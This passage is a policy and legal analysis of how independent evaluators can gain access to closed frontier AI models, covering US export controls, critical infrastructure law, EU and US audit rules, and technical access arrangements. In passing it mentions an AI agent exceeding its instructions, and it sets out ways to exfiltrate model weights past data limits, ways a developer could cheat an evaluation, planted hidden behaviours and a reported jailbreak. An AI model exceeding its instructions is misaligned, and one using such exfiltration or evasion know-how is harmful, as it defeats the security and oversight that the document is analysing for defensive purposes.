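Mayer Brown reports that the June letter relied on two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The provision supports the government's case by mentioning interim controls imposed by telling a company that it needs a licence. But it covers technologies that agencies have identified through a process that includes public comment, and no such process is known to have taken place for Fable or Mythos.

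The other ground was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence. The rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but BIS used it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The government could reply that a Russian agent can open an account from Canada. That is true, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online product.

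It is also unclear what the letter controlled. Rozenshtein distinguishes the weights, the dangerous information a model can produce, and any use of the running model. Weights fit export law best, but a control on them would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. A control on dangerous outputs is also plausible, because instructions for a cyberattack may count as technology. The letter applied to all use of both models, including use that produced nothing dangerous, and the government could justify that only by showing Anthropic's filters did not work.

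Even when no letter exists, if a test gets a model to write working attack software, emailing that software to a colleague abroad may itself be an export. Some exemptions cover reporting software flaws so that someone can fix them, but an evaluator should check whether one applies before running the test.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the letter in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The act exempts export decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies, so Legion would have to show that the department clearly went beyond its powers or violated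 the Constitution.

There appears to be no public ruling on whether the letter was lawful. The withdrawal a week later gave Legion most of what it wanted, so a court may treat the case as moot unless it expects the dispute to recur. An evaluator could bring a similar suit over a future letter, but most litigation takes longer than 18 days.

### The free-speech argument

American courts have treated export controls on code as a free-speech question since the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court heard the case of a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may still regulate what code does if it has a strong enough interest.

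The reasoning in *Junger* fits weights poorly, because nobody reads several trillion numbers to learn what their author thinks. Lawyers could argue instead that users have a right to receive a model's answers. American courts have long recognised a right to receive information from a willing speaker, but whether a model's output is speech remains unsettled. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a 2025 case against Character.AI.

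The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the UK institute could not bring a First Amendment claim itself. Anthropic or an American evaluator could, at least if the developer wanted to share the model and only the government was preventing it. The First Amendment does not force a developer to give access to its weights if it refuses.

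An evaluator's free-speech claim is strongest when it wants to discuss its own work. A rule that required a licence to tell a foreign colleague that a model ignores its safeguards when asked in Welsh would restrain speech in advance, and courts are very hostile to such restraints. The June letter did not impose such a rule.

### The government's security case

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, defended the June letter. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export control only after it refused. If he is right, any user account could have given access to the model's full abilities, and an ordinary rule would have taken months. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning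 but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

Officials can also reasonably worry that outside testing itself raises the risk of theft, because each additional organisation that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

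Anthropic disputed the facts. It said the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known. Other public models could find them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which BIS did not restrict. The government had described its evidence to Anthropic only verbally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS normally uses such letters for exports to specific customers, often Chinese buyers of chip equipment, and that singling out Anthropic led some people to suspect a political motive.

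American courts sometimes check claims of this kind. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026. In a separate case about that label, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record justifying the government's actions as "slim". An export letter is harder to test this way because court review is limited.

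An outside evaluator could have settled much of the argument by running the jailbreak on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and reporting whether the attack software from Fable 5 was any more dangerous. The UK institute was well placed to do this, but the letter stopped it. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees might have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If Sacks described the jailbreak accurately, the case for briefly withdrawing Fable 5 from the public seems respectable. The case for cutting off an ally's testing institute is much weaker, particularly if the institute could have worked on servers in the United States under American supervision.

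### What each access seeker can still do

**American agencies** gain the most from export control. Giving a model to American officials in the United States is not an export, and the threat of a letter gives a developer a reason to cooperate. An agency still has to be careful with foreign contractors and joint projects. The American and British institutes tested models together in 2024, and the British members of such a team would need a licence under a letter like June's.

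**Foreign regulators** have no special status under the EAR. The staff of the EU's AI Office and most of its experts are foreign persons, and testing in Dublin does not avoid the rules because an American model remains subject to the EAR there. If BIS has not sent the developer a letter requiring a licence, the developer normally doesn't need one to show them its weights. If BIS has, the developer must apply, and the EU may order it to provide access that US law prohibits. Before setting a deadline, a regulator should therefore ask whether BIS has told the developer that it needs a licence for this model, which recipients the requirement covers, and when the developer applied.

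**Mixed-nationality research teams** have the most complicated position. If BIS controlled a model's weights as technology for all destinations, a team of four might need licences as follows:

| Team member | Licence needed to show them the weights? |
|---|---|
| Indian citizen with US permanent residence, in Boston | No |
| British student on a visa, in Boston | Yes, for a deemed export to the UK |
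| German citizen in Berlin | Yes, for an export to Germany |
| American citizen in London | Probably, because the weights or the technology would leave the US |

The team could let the member with permanent residence work with the weights and give everyone else only the scores. This is workable, but three of the four authors would be putting their names to results they could not check. The team should also check whom any exemption covers. The second June letter covered "foreign national employees", which may not include a student, volunteer or contractor. Hiring only American citizens is legally risky too, because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship and the Justice Department has penalised employers who used export rules as an excuse for it.

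**Affected people abroad** may lose even black-box access. On 12 June, for example, a Polish author collecting evidence that Fable 5 can recite a novel could no longer prompt the model, and might have had to wait until July to do so again. Anyone in that position should save the evidence while the model is still available. If the author sues in an American court, an American expert would be the easier choice, because showing controlled weights to a Polish expert would need a licence even if a protective order allowed it.

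### British, European and Chinese controls

British export law depends mostly on where the technology goes. The UK's list of controlled items does not appear to name model weights, but an exporter may still need a licence if it knows that something unlisted will contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses abroad. Emailing controlled technology out of the country counts as an export. Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a Chinese researcher can usually examine a British developer's weights in London without an export licence, although some foreign researchers in sensitive subjects need a security clearance before they can get a visa.

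The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items works similarly. Its list doesn't appear to name weights either, and most transfers between member states need no licence. Making listed software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU is an export, so a developer can't avoid the rules by keeping the file on a server in Paris and giving someone in the United States a password. For unlisted weights, that person would normally need only the developer's permission. Mistral could therefore show its closed weights to evaluators of almost any nationality. No American company can promise this, because BIS may send it a letter requiring a licence.

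China's Export Control Law of 2020 is closer to the American system. It covers transfers of controlled items from Chinese people and companies to foreign ones, which can include transfers inside China. A separate catalogue of restricted technologies has included personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020, which gave the Chinese government a say in the sale of TikTok. The developer of a closed Chinese model may need government approval before a foreign evaluator can examine it. Most foreign evaluators have not faced this question, because the best-known Chinese developers publish their weights.

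## Critical infrastructure: inspection by the state and secrecy towards the public

An evaluator who faces no export control barrier may still be told that a model is "critical infrastructure" and therefore too sensitive for outsiders. As of December 2026, the public lists of critical sectors in the US, the EU, the UK and Australia do not include model weights or AI developers. Most cover the data centres and cloud services that hold the weights, though the American list does not treat data centres as a separate sector. The category still affects audits because it can bring state inspectors into data centres and keep what they learn secret from everyone else.

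### What governments have put on their lists

| Jurisdiction | What the list covers | Weights and AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| US | 16 sectors, including energy, communications and information technology | Not a sector, though a non-profit has proposed one |
| EU | Cloud and data centre providers, among many others | Not listed, though some developers may count as cloud providers |
| UK | Data centres since September 2024; cloud providers have had legal duties since 2018 | Not listed, though a pending bill may reach some as suppliers |
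| Australia | 11 sectors, including data storage or processing | Not listed |

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would debilitate security, the economy or public health. The president decides which sectors qualify. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) objects that the data centre industry is not one of them, so no federal agency would lead the response to an attack on it. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the government mostly treated AI data centres like any others, with no security requirements specific to them.

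In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. Its proposal, *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), explicitly includes model weights in the sector, along with data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to users. When the government renewed its list of sectors in 2024, it did not add the space industry or the bioeconomy, partly because other agencies already regulated space and the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. The non-profit argues that AI is different because no existing regulator covers its risks, and because threats such as the theft of weights have no parallel in other sectors. The second claim seems overstated, since drug companies and chipmakers also have secrets worth stealing. Stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen chip design, though, because they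 can run on rented computers and don't require a factory.

A developer could also join the list without a new sector. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can now add single companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, expects the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic eventually. The Commerce Department let infrastructure operators use Mythos 5 in June, but that didn't make the model itself critical infrastructure.

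The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This promised them help in an emergency but imposed no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add those duties by making data centres an essential service, like power or water. As introduced in November 2025, the bill covered sites with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Ten megawatts can power several thousand advanced AI chips, so a large AI training site would qualify.

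The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords will return to the bill on 7 December. Its provisions will not take effect immediately after it passes. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* notes that the government intends to bring them into force through secondary legislation and still has to write codes of practice.

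### Security duties and inspections

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets out the most detailed inspection powers. Its strictest rules apply to "essential entities", which include most cloud and data centre providers with at least 250 staff, or with turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. These entities must manage the risks to their systems, check the security of their suppliers, and report a significant incident within 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month.

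Article 32 lets the national authority:

- inspect premises, including at random
- order regular, targeted or ad hoc security audits, by its own staff or an independent body
- scan systems for weaknesses
- demand data, documents and other information necessary for its supervision
- demand evidence that the company follows its own security policies.

The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state writes these rules into its own law, and several were late, so anyone seeking access should check the national text.

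A developer may fall under the directive without being listed. The preamble counts software that customers use over the internet as a cloud service, which arguably covers a paid chatbot or programming interface. A company from outside the EU that sells such a service there has to appoint a representative in a member state. However, running data centres solely for its own use doesn't make the company a data centre provider. Irish inspectors also have no power to enter a building in the United States.

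British inspectors already have similar powers over cloud providers. Under the 2018 regulations they can enter premises, copy information, and run tests or order the company to run them. The bill would extend the regime to data centres, with the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as in the EU. According to Business Quarter, companies would also have to report significant incidents that compromise security without interrupting a service. This is important for weights because copying them doesn't interrupt the service.

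In the US, designation as critical infrastructure mainly brings help. CyberScoop lists free security software, incident response and tailored threat intelligence among the benefits. Designation does not give CISA a general power to inspect. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a designated AI sector to report incidents under a 2022 act. It also wants Congress to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres.

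Singapore will instead require licences for about two-thirds of its 70 data centres under a bill passed in October, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

### Whether these powers reach the model

These inspections test how well a company protects its systems. Suppose a developer keeps a closed model in a rented data centre near Paris. A NIS2 inspector can ask who can log in, whether the weights are encrypted, and whether an alarm sounds if someone starts copying terabytes of data. The inspector has no reason to ask whether the model would help a user grow a pathogen, so the developer could pass the inspection even if it would.

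NIS2's wording does leave some room for tests of the model itself, because it defines security as protecting the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data and services. If an intruder altered the weights, their integrity would be in question. An inspector could find a change made after release without testing the model, by comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the original one. But if someone had planted a hidden behaviour during training, the checksum would match, and an inspector would have to examine how the model behaves, perhaps by reading its activations.

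AI agents create a second opening for state inspection. A power company may let an agent change settings on its network. If the agent exceeds its instructions and shuts something down, that counts as an ordinary security incident, and the authority can ask what tests the company ran before relying on the agent. NIS2 also requires companies to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier and the quality of its products. An authority could therefore ask the power company for evidence about the model, and the power company could ask the developer. An access seeker worried about a model in a power grid might get further by writing to the energy regulator than to the developer.

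Article 32 of NIS2 allows access to data "necessary" for supervision under the directive, so an authority could hardly use it to study whether a model is politically biased, has memorised novels or would help with weapons. The AI Act's access orders suit those questions much better for general-purpose models.

### The British amendment on AI

The UK may go further. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI cyberattacks and loss of control, for instance by having organisations report near misses.

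A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says its purpose is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the amendment, Smith (2026) describes a much wider power that would let ministers order inspections of AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models, and punish those that refuse.

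Smith's reading relies on the bill's category of critical suppliers, which regulators can designate because an essential service depends on them. Smith says that if an energy company builds on a model, even one with open weights, both the model and its developer could fall within that category. An order to test a model would then cover its behaviour as well as its security, and Britain would have a power to compel testing that the UK AI Security Institute lacks.

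The two descriptions are compatible, since a government can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. Later regulations will settle most of the detail, and the government has promised to consult industry before making them. Independent evaluators with views on what the tests should include would do well to respond. Nobody can rely on the power until the bill and the regulations are in force.

### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

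Companies are reluctant to tell a government about their weaknesses if competitors or plaintiffs' lawyers can read what they submit. In 2002 Congress created Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), a status for security information that companies voluntarily give to what is now CISA. The information must concern the security of critical infrastructure and not normally be public, and the company must request protection when submitting it. The company doesn't have to belong to a listed sector, so an AI developer may already be able to use the scheme for some of its reports.

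Suppose a developer sends CISA an account of how a thief could get its weights out of a data centre that serves several hospitals. If CISA accepts it as PCII:

- CISA must refuse a freedom-of-information request for it, and so must any state or local agency that receives a copy.
- Nobody may use it directly in a civil suit without the developer's written consent, provided the developer submitted it in good faith.
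- An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year.
- Committees of Congress, GAO and criminal investigators can still see it.

As a result, outside researchers who wanted to check whether a developer had fixed a weakness it reported could not get the report or CISA's analysis of it from the government.

An affected person with a lawsuit is better off, because the protection covers what the government received, not information obtained independently. In 2009 a California appeals court ruled that a county had to release its digital maps under state law, even though it had submitted them to the federal scheme. The court held that the federal protection binds governments that receive such information, not the body that submitted it. By the same reasoning, a developer that sent its weights to CISA could not use PCII to keep its own copy from a court,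 and an author could still seek inspection of the model under a protective order.

PCII covers only voluntary submissions, so a compulsory reporting scheme needs its own secrecy rules. The 2022 act that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to apply to AI, for example, exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests and bars litigants from obtaining them or using them as evidence. Documents that a company would have written anyway, such as its server logs, remain available, so a lawyer should request those rather than the company's reports to the government.

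The meetings where officials and infrastructure companies discuss threats are also closed. They take place in ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils that the Department of Homeland Security launched in July 2026. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that CISA appoints the members and that the councils are exempt from the federal law on open advisory meetings. CISA does have to post agendas, according to the defence technology association AFCEA, so an outsider might learn the subject and date of any discussion of model security.

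In Australia, revealing protected information under the critical infrastructure act can bring up to two years in prison. That information can include the fact that the government has listed a system among the most sensitive. The EU's NIS2 directive allows more disclosure. Authorities can warn the public about an incident and order a company to publish aspects of its violations. If they suspect that a security failure has exposed personal data, they must tell the data protection authority.

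The British bill would require providers to notify customers whom an incident has probably harmed, but a data centre's customer is usually another company. If someone stole a model that had memorised home addresses, the data centre would tell the developer, and the residents would have to rely on data protection law to hear about it. Telecompaper adds that the government wants to limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under that limit, a Japanese or Brazilian regulator would not benefit from a British inspection.

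### Whether to designate weights

The best reason for designation is the risk of theft. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that developers have commercial reasons to protect their own property but lack the resources to hold off a hostile state. Data centres are also at risk of physical attack, and CyberScoop mentions Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's. A government can share intelligence about attackers that no company could collect itself. Better security might also help evaluators, because a developer whose servers had passed a state inspection would find it harder to argue that outside tests on them were too risky.

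Designation could also provide a permanent inspector. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to Anthropic's newest models twice in 2026 because its access depended on goodwill and American permission. An inspectorate with statutory powers can return every year, whoever is in office, and learn how a company's systems change.

This argument depends on the inspector having enough staff and the right skills. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, reports that CISA lost about a third of its workforce in the first year of the Trump administration, and that about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearances in September. An agency this short of staff could check locks and passwords at a few sites, but it would struggle to test a frontier model. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicts that departments would fight over which of them leads on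 AI. Smith objects to the British version for a different reason, citing research that found companies had already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. More inspections might add to those delays, although the figure doesn't show that they would.

For people seeking access, the main drawback of critical infrastructure designation is that it favours those the government has already vetted. Clearances often depend on citizenship, so designation would tend to exclude the same foreign evaluators that an export letter excludes, and for longer. It would also make a refusal hard to challenge. An evaluator can answer a trade secret objection by signing a confidentiality agreement, but has no comparable answer when a developer says that officials consider the model too sensitive and that the reasons are secret.

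For now, an evaluator who is told that the weights are critical infrastructure should ask which law makes them so. The developer will probably cite the status of the data centre. That status is a fair reason to keep visitors out of the server room, and perhaps to refuse a copy of the weights, but it is no reason why the developer's own staff could not run the evaluator's tests and return the scores.

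Governments can get most of the protection against theft by regulating the buildings, networks and companies that hold weights, without designating the weights themselves. If a legislature does designate weights, it should state that the designation leaves every other right of access intact and that findings about how a model behaves do not count as infrastructure information. Without the second rule, a developer could voluntarily give the government damaging safety test results and have the government's copy withheld from the public, just as the plans of its server room would be.

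## Arranging access for independent evaluators

Independent evaluators cannot compel access to a closed model, but a few laws and public promises strengthen their position when they negotiate with its developer. The access agreement should specify where the weights stay, who runs the tests and what the evaluator may take away, because those details determine which laws on secrets, copyright, personal data and exports apply.

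### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is probably the most useful document for an evaluator to cite. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk promise to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

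The Code does not specify what this includes, only that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes an access level for each of these standards.

| Level and standard | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Standing instructions, topics left out of the training data, how well the safety filters work | At least 20 business days |
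| AL2, state of the art | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Also the product's settings and the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, more innovative | Also activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

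The Commission may read the Code differently. "Best practice" is also a weak standard for an evaluator to rely on, because it depends on what developers already do. If none of them lets outsiders compute gradients, a developer can refuse and still follow best practice.

Evaluators have a stronger case when they ask for enough time, because the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. A developer may change its model during a longer test, so an evaluator should ask to repeat the most important tests on the version it releases.

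The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories promise some evaluators free access to the most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, including the reasoning each generates before answering. They must also publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. An evaluator can't sue a developer for breaking the Code, but can complain to the AI Office.

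### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of access to company data, but not to model weights. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator can approve a researcher and require the company to provide data for a study of systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the study's funding, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge.

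A separate part of the article lets a wider group of researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

The article has a separate paragraph on how a company's algorithms work, and only regulators can use it to demand an explanation. This weakens the argument a researcher could make that a file of weights is data. The company can also ask the regulator to change a request that would seriously weaken its security or expose trade secrets, and a request for weights would do both. It must then suggest an alternative, which may be useful. Someone who suspects that Grok, the chatbot built into X, gives voters the wrong election date would learn more from records of its answers than from its weights.

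The article mostly does not cover developers that sell only API access to a model. Researchers should check the Commission's list of designated services before drafting a request.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people who test a system in good faith from legal action or other retaliation. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to sue such testers or suspend their accounts. One way to stop criminals from claiming this protection by posing as researchers is to have an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance.

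Signatories to the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test their released models, as long as the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure and do not disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or endanger the public. The developer can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. An evaluator could propose the same limit in any contract, even with a developer that never signed the Code.

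A developer's promise binds only the developer, so protecting evaluators from claims by authors or regulators would need legislation. A safe harbour also doesn't oblige anyone to provide access.

### The American auditor laws of 2026

Several American states now want developers to hire outside auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes furthest. From 1 January 2028, developers of the largest models must commission an independent audit every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

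The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Whether this covers weights is doubtful, because the audit checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and the law's reporting rules, and an auditor can check much of that from documents. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying and even note-taking.

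Under the Illinois law, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer can therefore arrange early tests without having to publish the reports required at release.

A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give auditors a stronger claim to access. The largest developers would have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate, as well as whether they are followed. The organisation would have access to records, staff and "systems". Security restrictions would have to be narrowly tailored, and the organisation would have to report any significant limit on its access. If it needed to fine-tune a model to judge the developer's precautions, it could argue that the bill covered this, though the access clause does not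 mention weights.

The bill also lets a licensed organisation subcontract part of the work to specialists, so a small group that is good at one kind of test could get access without its own licence. The bill's immunity is narrower than a safe harbour. It protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, but not from a developer's claim that they leaked a secret.

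The bill went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Two other states have taken smaller steps. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia ordered a study of licensing for auditors and that California will set standards for them. California will also keep a register, and only those on it will be allowed to offer or conduct AI audits. An evaluator who plans to work there will need to know whether its tests count as an audit.

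None of these measures gives a right of access to an evaluator whom nobody has hired. The Illinois law bans financial ties between developer and auditor, and bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason not to ask for too much access.

### What evaluators have received so far

As of January 2026, no outside evaluator was publicly known to have had full access to a closed model's activations and gradients, according to *Expanding External Access*. Some had received more than chat access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters worked and where they were known to fail. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has been able to read the written reasoning of an OpenAI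 model.

METR also received a formal assurance from OpenAI that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance takes a developer little effort to provide and reveals no secrets. It is only as reliable as the developer, but it gives the evaluator a specific statement to cite if the internal results later become public.

Fine-tuning is the only weight-level access that developers have offered widely. OpenAI has sold it to ordinary customers for some models, so an evaluator may be able to buy it without a special arrangement. The customer version may have filters that reject harmful training data, and an evaluator testing for hidden abilities would need the developer to switch them off.

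*Expanding External Access* argues that developers could provide AL2 now, since existing contracts and technical safeguards can handle most of the risk. That seems right, because companies have already provided most of AL2's components separately.

### Delivering a copy

An evaluator who receives the weights can run any test on any suitable machine without the developer watching, but may have trouble getting such a machine. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each, running the model would require more memory still, and few non-profits have that many processors available.

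A model shared with outsiders can leak in full. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) attribute the leak to human and technical errors combined with weak protection in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

A developer could cheat by delivering a different version of the model from the one customers use, but the evaluator can check for this by comparing the two models' answers. After that, the developer cannot interfere with the tests. Readers have to trust the evaluator, because nobody else outside the company can repeat the work.

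### Working on the developer's premises

An evaluator in the developer's offices can run tests on the developer's machines, see how staff use the model and ask about odd results straight away. The weights are fairly safe there, but the developer's know-how is less safe. Staff may also see the evaluator's questions and train the next model to answer them.

The developer controls the machines, so it could load a weaker model or change the results. Either is harder to do with an expert in the room who can ask to see the commands and rerun a test without warning. But the expert still sees only what the developer shows them, as researchers found when they went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

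### A remote interface

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator send requests over the internet. The evaluator might ask for the activations from one layer while the model reads a given text, or have the model fine-tuned on 100 examples and then query the fine-tuned version. This allows nearly every weight-level test, and the evaluator can follow up on a surprising result within minutes.

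The answers evaluators receive can reveal parts of the model. Hurel and colleagues cite 2024 research in which outsiders recovered part of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface. Activations and gradients reveal more than that interface did. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the number of requests and rounding the figures they return.

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, because someone could plant a hidden behaviour or remove the safeguards. This is a good reason not to let an evaluator alter the model that customers use, but a much weaker reason to refuse fine-tuning, since the developer can make a separate copy for the evaluator and delete it afterwards.

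The evaluator cannot see which model answers, so a dishonest developer could send the requests to a safer one.

### Letting the developer run the auditor's code

The arrangement that reveals least without special technology has four steps:

1. The evaluator writes a test program and tries it out on an open model.
2. The developer's staff read the program to make sure that it won't send out anything secret.
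3. They run it on the closed model.
4. They return the results that both sides agreed on in advance, such as a table of success rates.

This works well for questions the evaluator can specify completely, such as how likely the model is to reproduce each page of a novel. It works badly for exploration, because every new idea has to go through the same four steps. The staff also see all the test questions.

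Cheating is easiest when the developer's staff run the evaluator's program. They could run it on another model, leave out the worst results or make up the numbers. An evaluator can make this harder by including questions whose answers it can check on the public product, asking for a checksum of the weights before and after the test, and asking to watch the staff repeat a randomly chosen part of the test. Careful cheating might still go undetected, so this arrangement suits a developer whose honesty is not the main concern.

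### Enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer loads the encrypted weights, the evaluator loads the encrypted test, and the enclave releases only the agreed result. The chip also signs a statement of which program it ran. This keeps the evaluator from seeing the weights and the developer from learning the test questions.

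OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, using a small model whose weights were already public. A frontier model spread over many processors is a much harder case. *Expanding External Access* notes that the parties still have to be online at the same time and that the tools need to become more efficient.

The evaluator has to trust the chip and whoever has physical access to it. In 2025 university researchers extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The owner of a machine could use such keys to forge the signed statement, so it is better to put the enclave in a data centre that belongs to neither the developer nor the evaluator.

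A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of hardware. The developer publishes a short code computed from the weights and cannot later find different weights that produce the same code. The developer then proves that a result came from running the agreed calculation on those weights, and the evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than the calculation itself, so for now the method suits small models.

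Both methods can prove that a test ran on a particular file, but not that customers use the same file. The evaluator still has to check that separately, for instance by comparing the tested model's answers with the public product's.

### How long it would take to smuggle out a model

When the weights stay on the developer's servers, a limit on outgoing data can make theft over the network very slow. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the servers can send out no more than one gigabyte a day, extracting the file takes about five and a half years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. Anthropic announced limits of this kind for its systems in May 2025.

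The limit does not protect against everything:

- A thief could compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, and finish in 500 days.
- A model with ten billion parameters would take only 20 days at two bytes each.
- If the limit applies to each account separately, 20 accounts could extract the full two terabytes in 100 days.
- Someone could walk out with a disk, or an employee could raise the limit.
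- A gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of text. A competitor could use a few days' worth of answers to train its own model to imitate the original.
- A description of how the developer built the model might take up ten pages.

A limit like this can also delay the evaluator's work. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes per number, one gigabyte holds the activations for only 50,000 tokens. An evaluator with 3,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each would wait 30 days for them. The solution is to do the analysis on the developer's servers. For example, averaging the activations over each transcript there would reduce the download to 60 megabytes.

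The developer cannot apply such a tight limit to the servers that handle customer requests, because they send out far more than a gigabyte a day. It would have to run the evaluation on separate machines, which costs money but also keeps the evaluator away from customers' data.

### Which laws each arrangement triggers

The table assumes a closed model that is not anonymous and has memorised some protected text. The last column applies only if the US government has placed an export control on the model.

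| Arrangement | Does it disclose a secret? | Does it make a copy? | Personal data | Export or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a copy | Yes, all the weights | Yes, on the evaluator's machines | The evaluator processes it; sending it out of the EU is a transfer | Yes, if the copy goes abroad or to a foreign person in the US |
| Working on the premises | Yes, whatever the evaluator sees | Not outside the developer | The evaluator processes what it views | Yes, if a foreign person inspects the weights in the US |
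| Remote interface | Partly, through activations, gradients and design details | Not outside the developer, though fine-tuning makes an altered copy on its servers | The evaluator processes what it receives; viewing it from outside the EU is a transfer | Unclear for activations and gradients; the June 2026 letter covered even ordinary queries |
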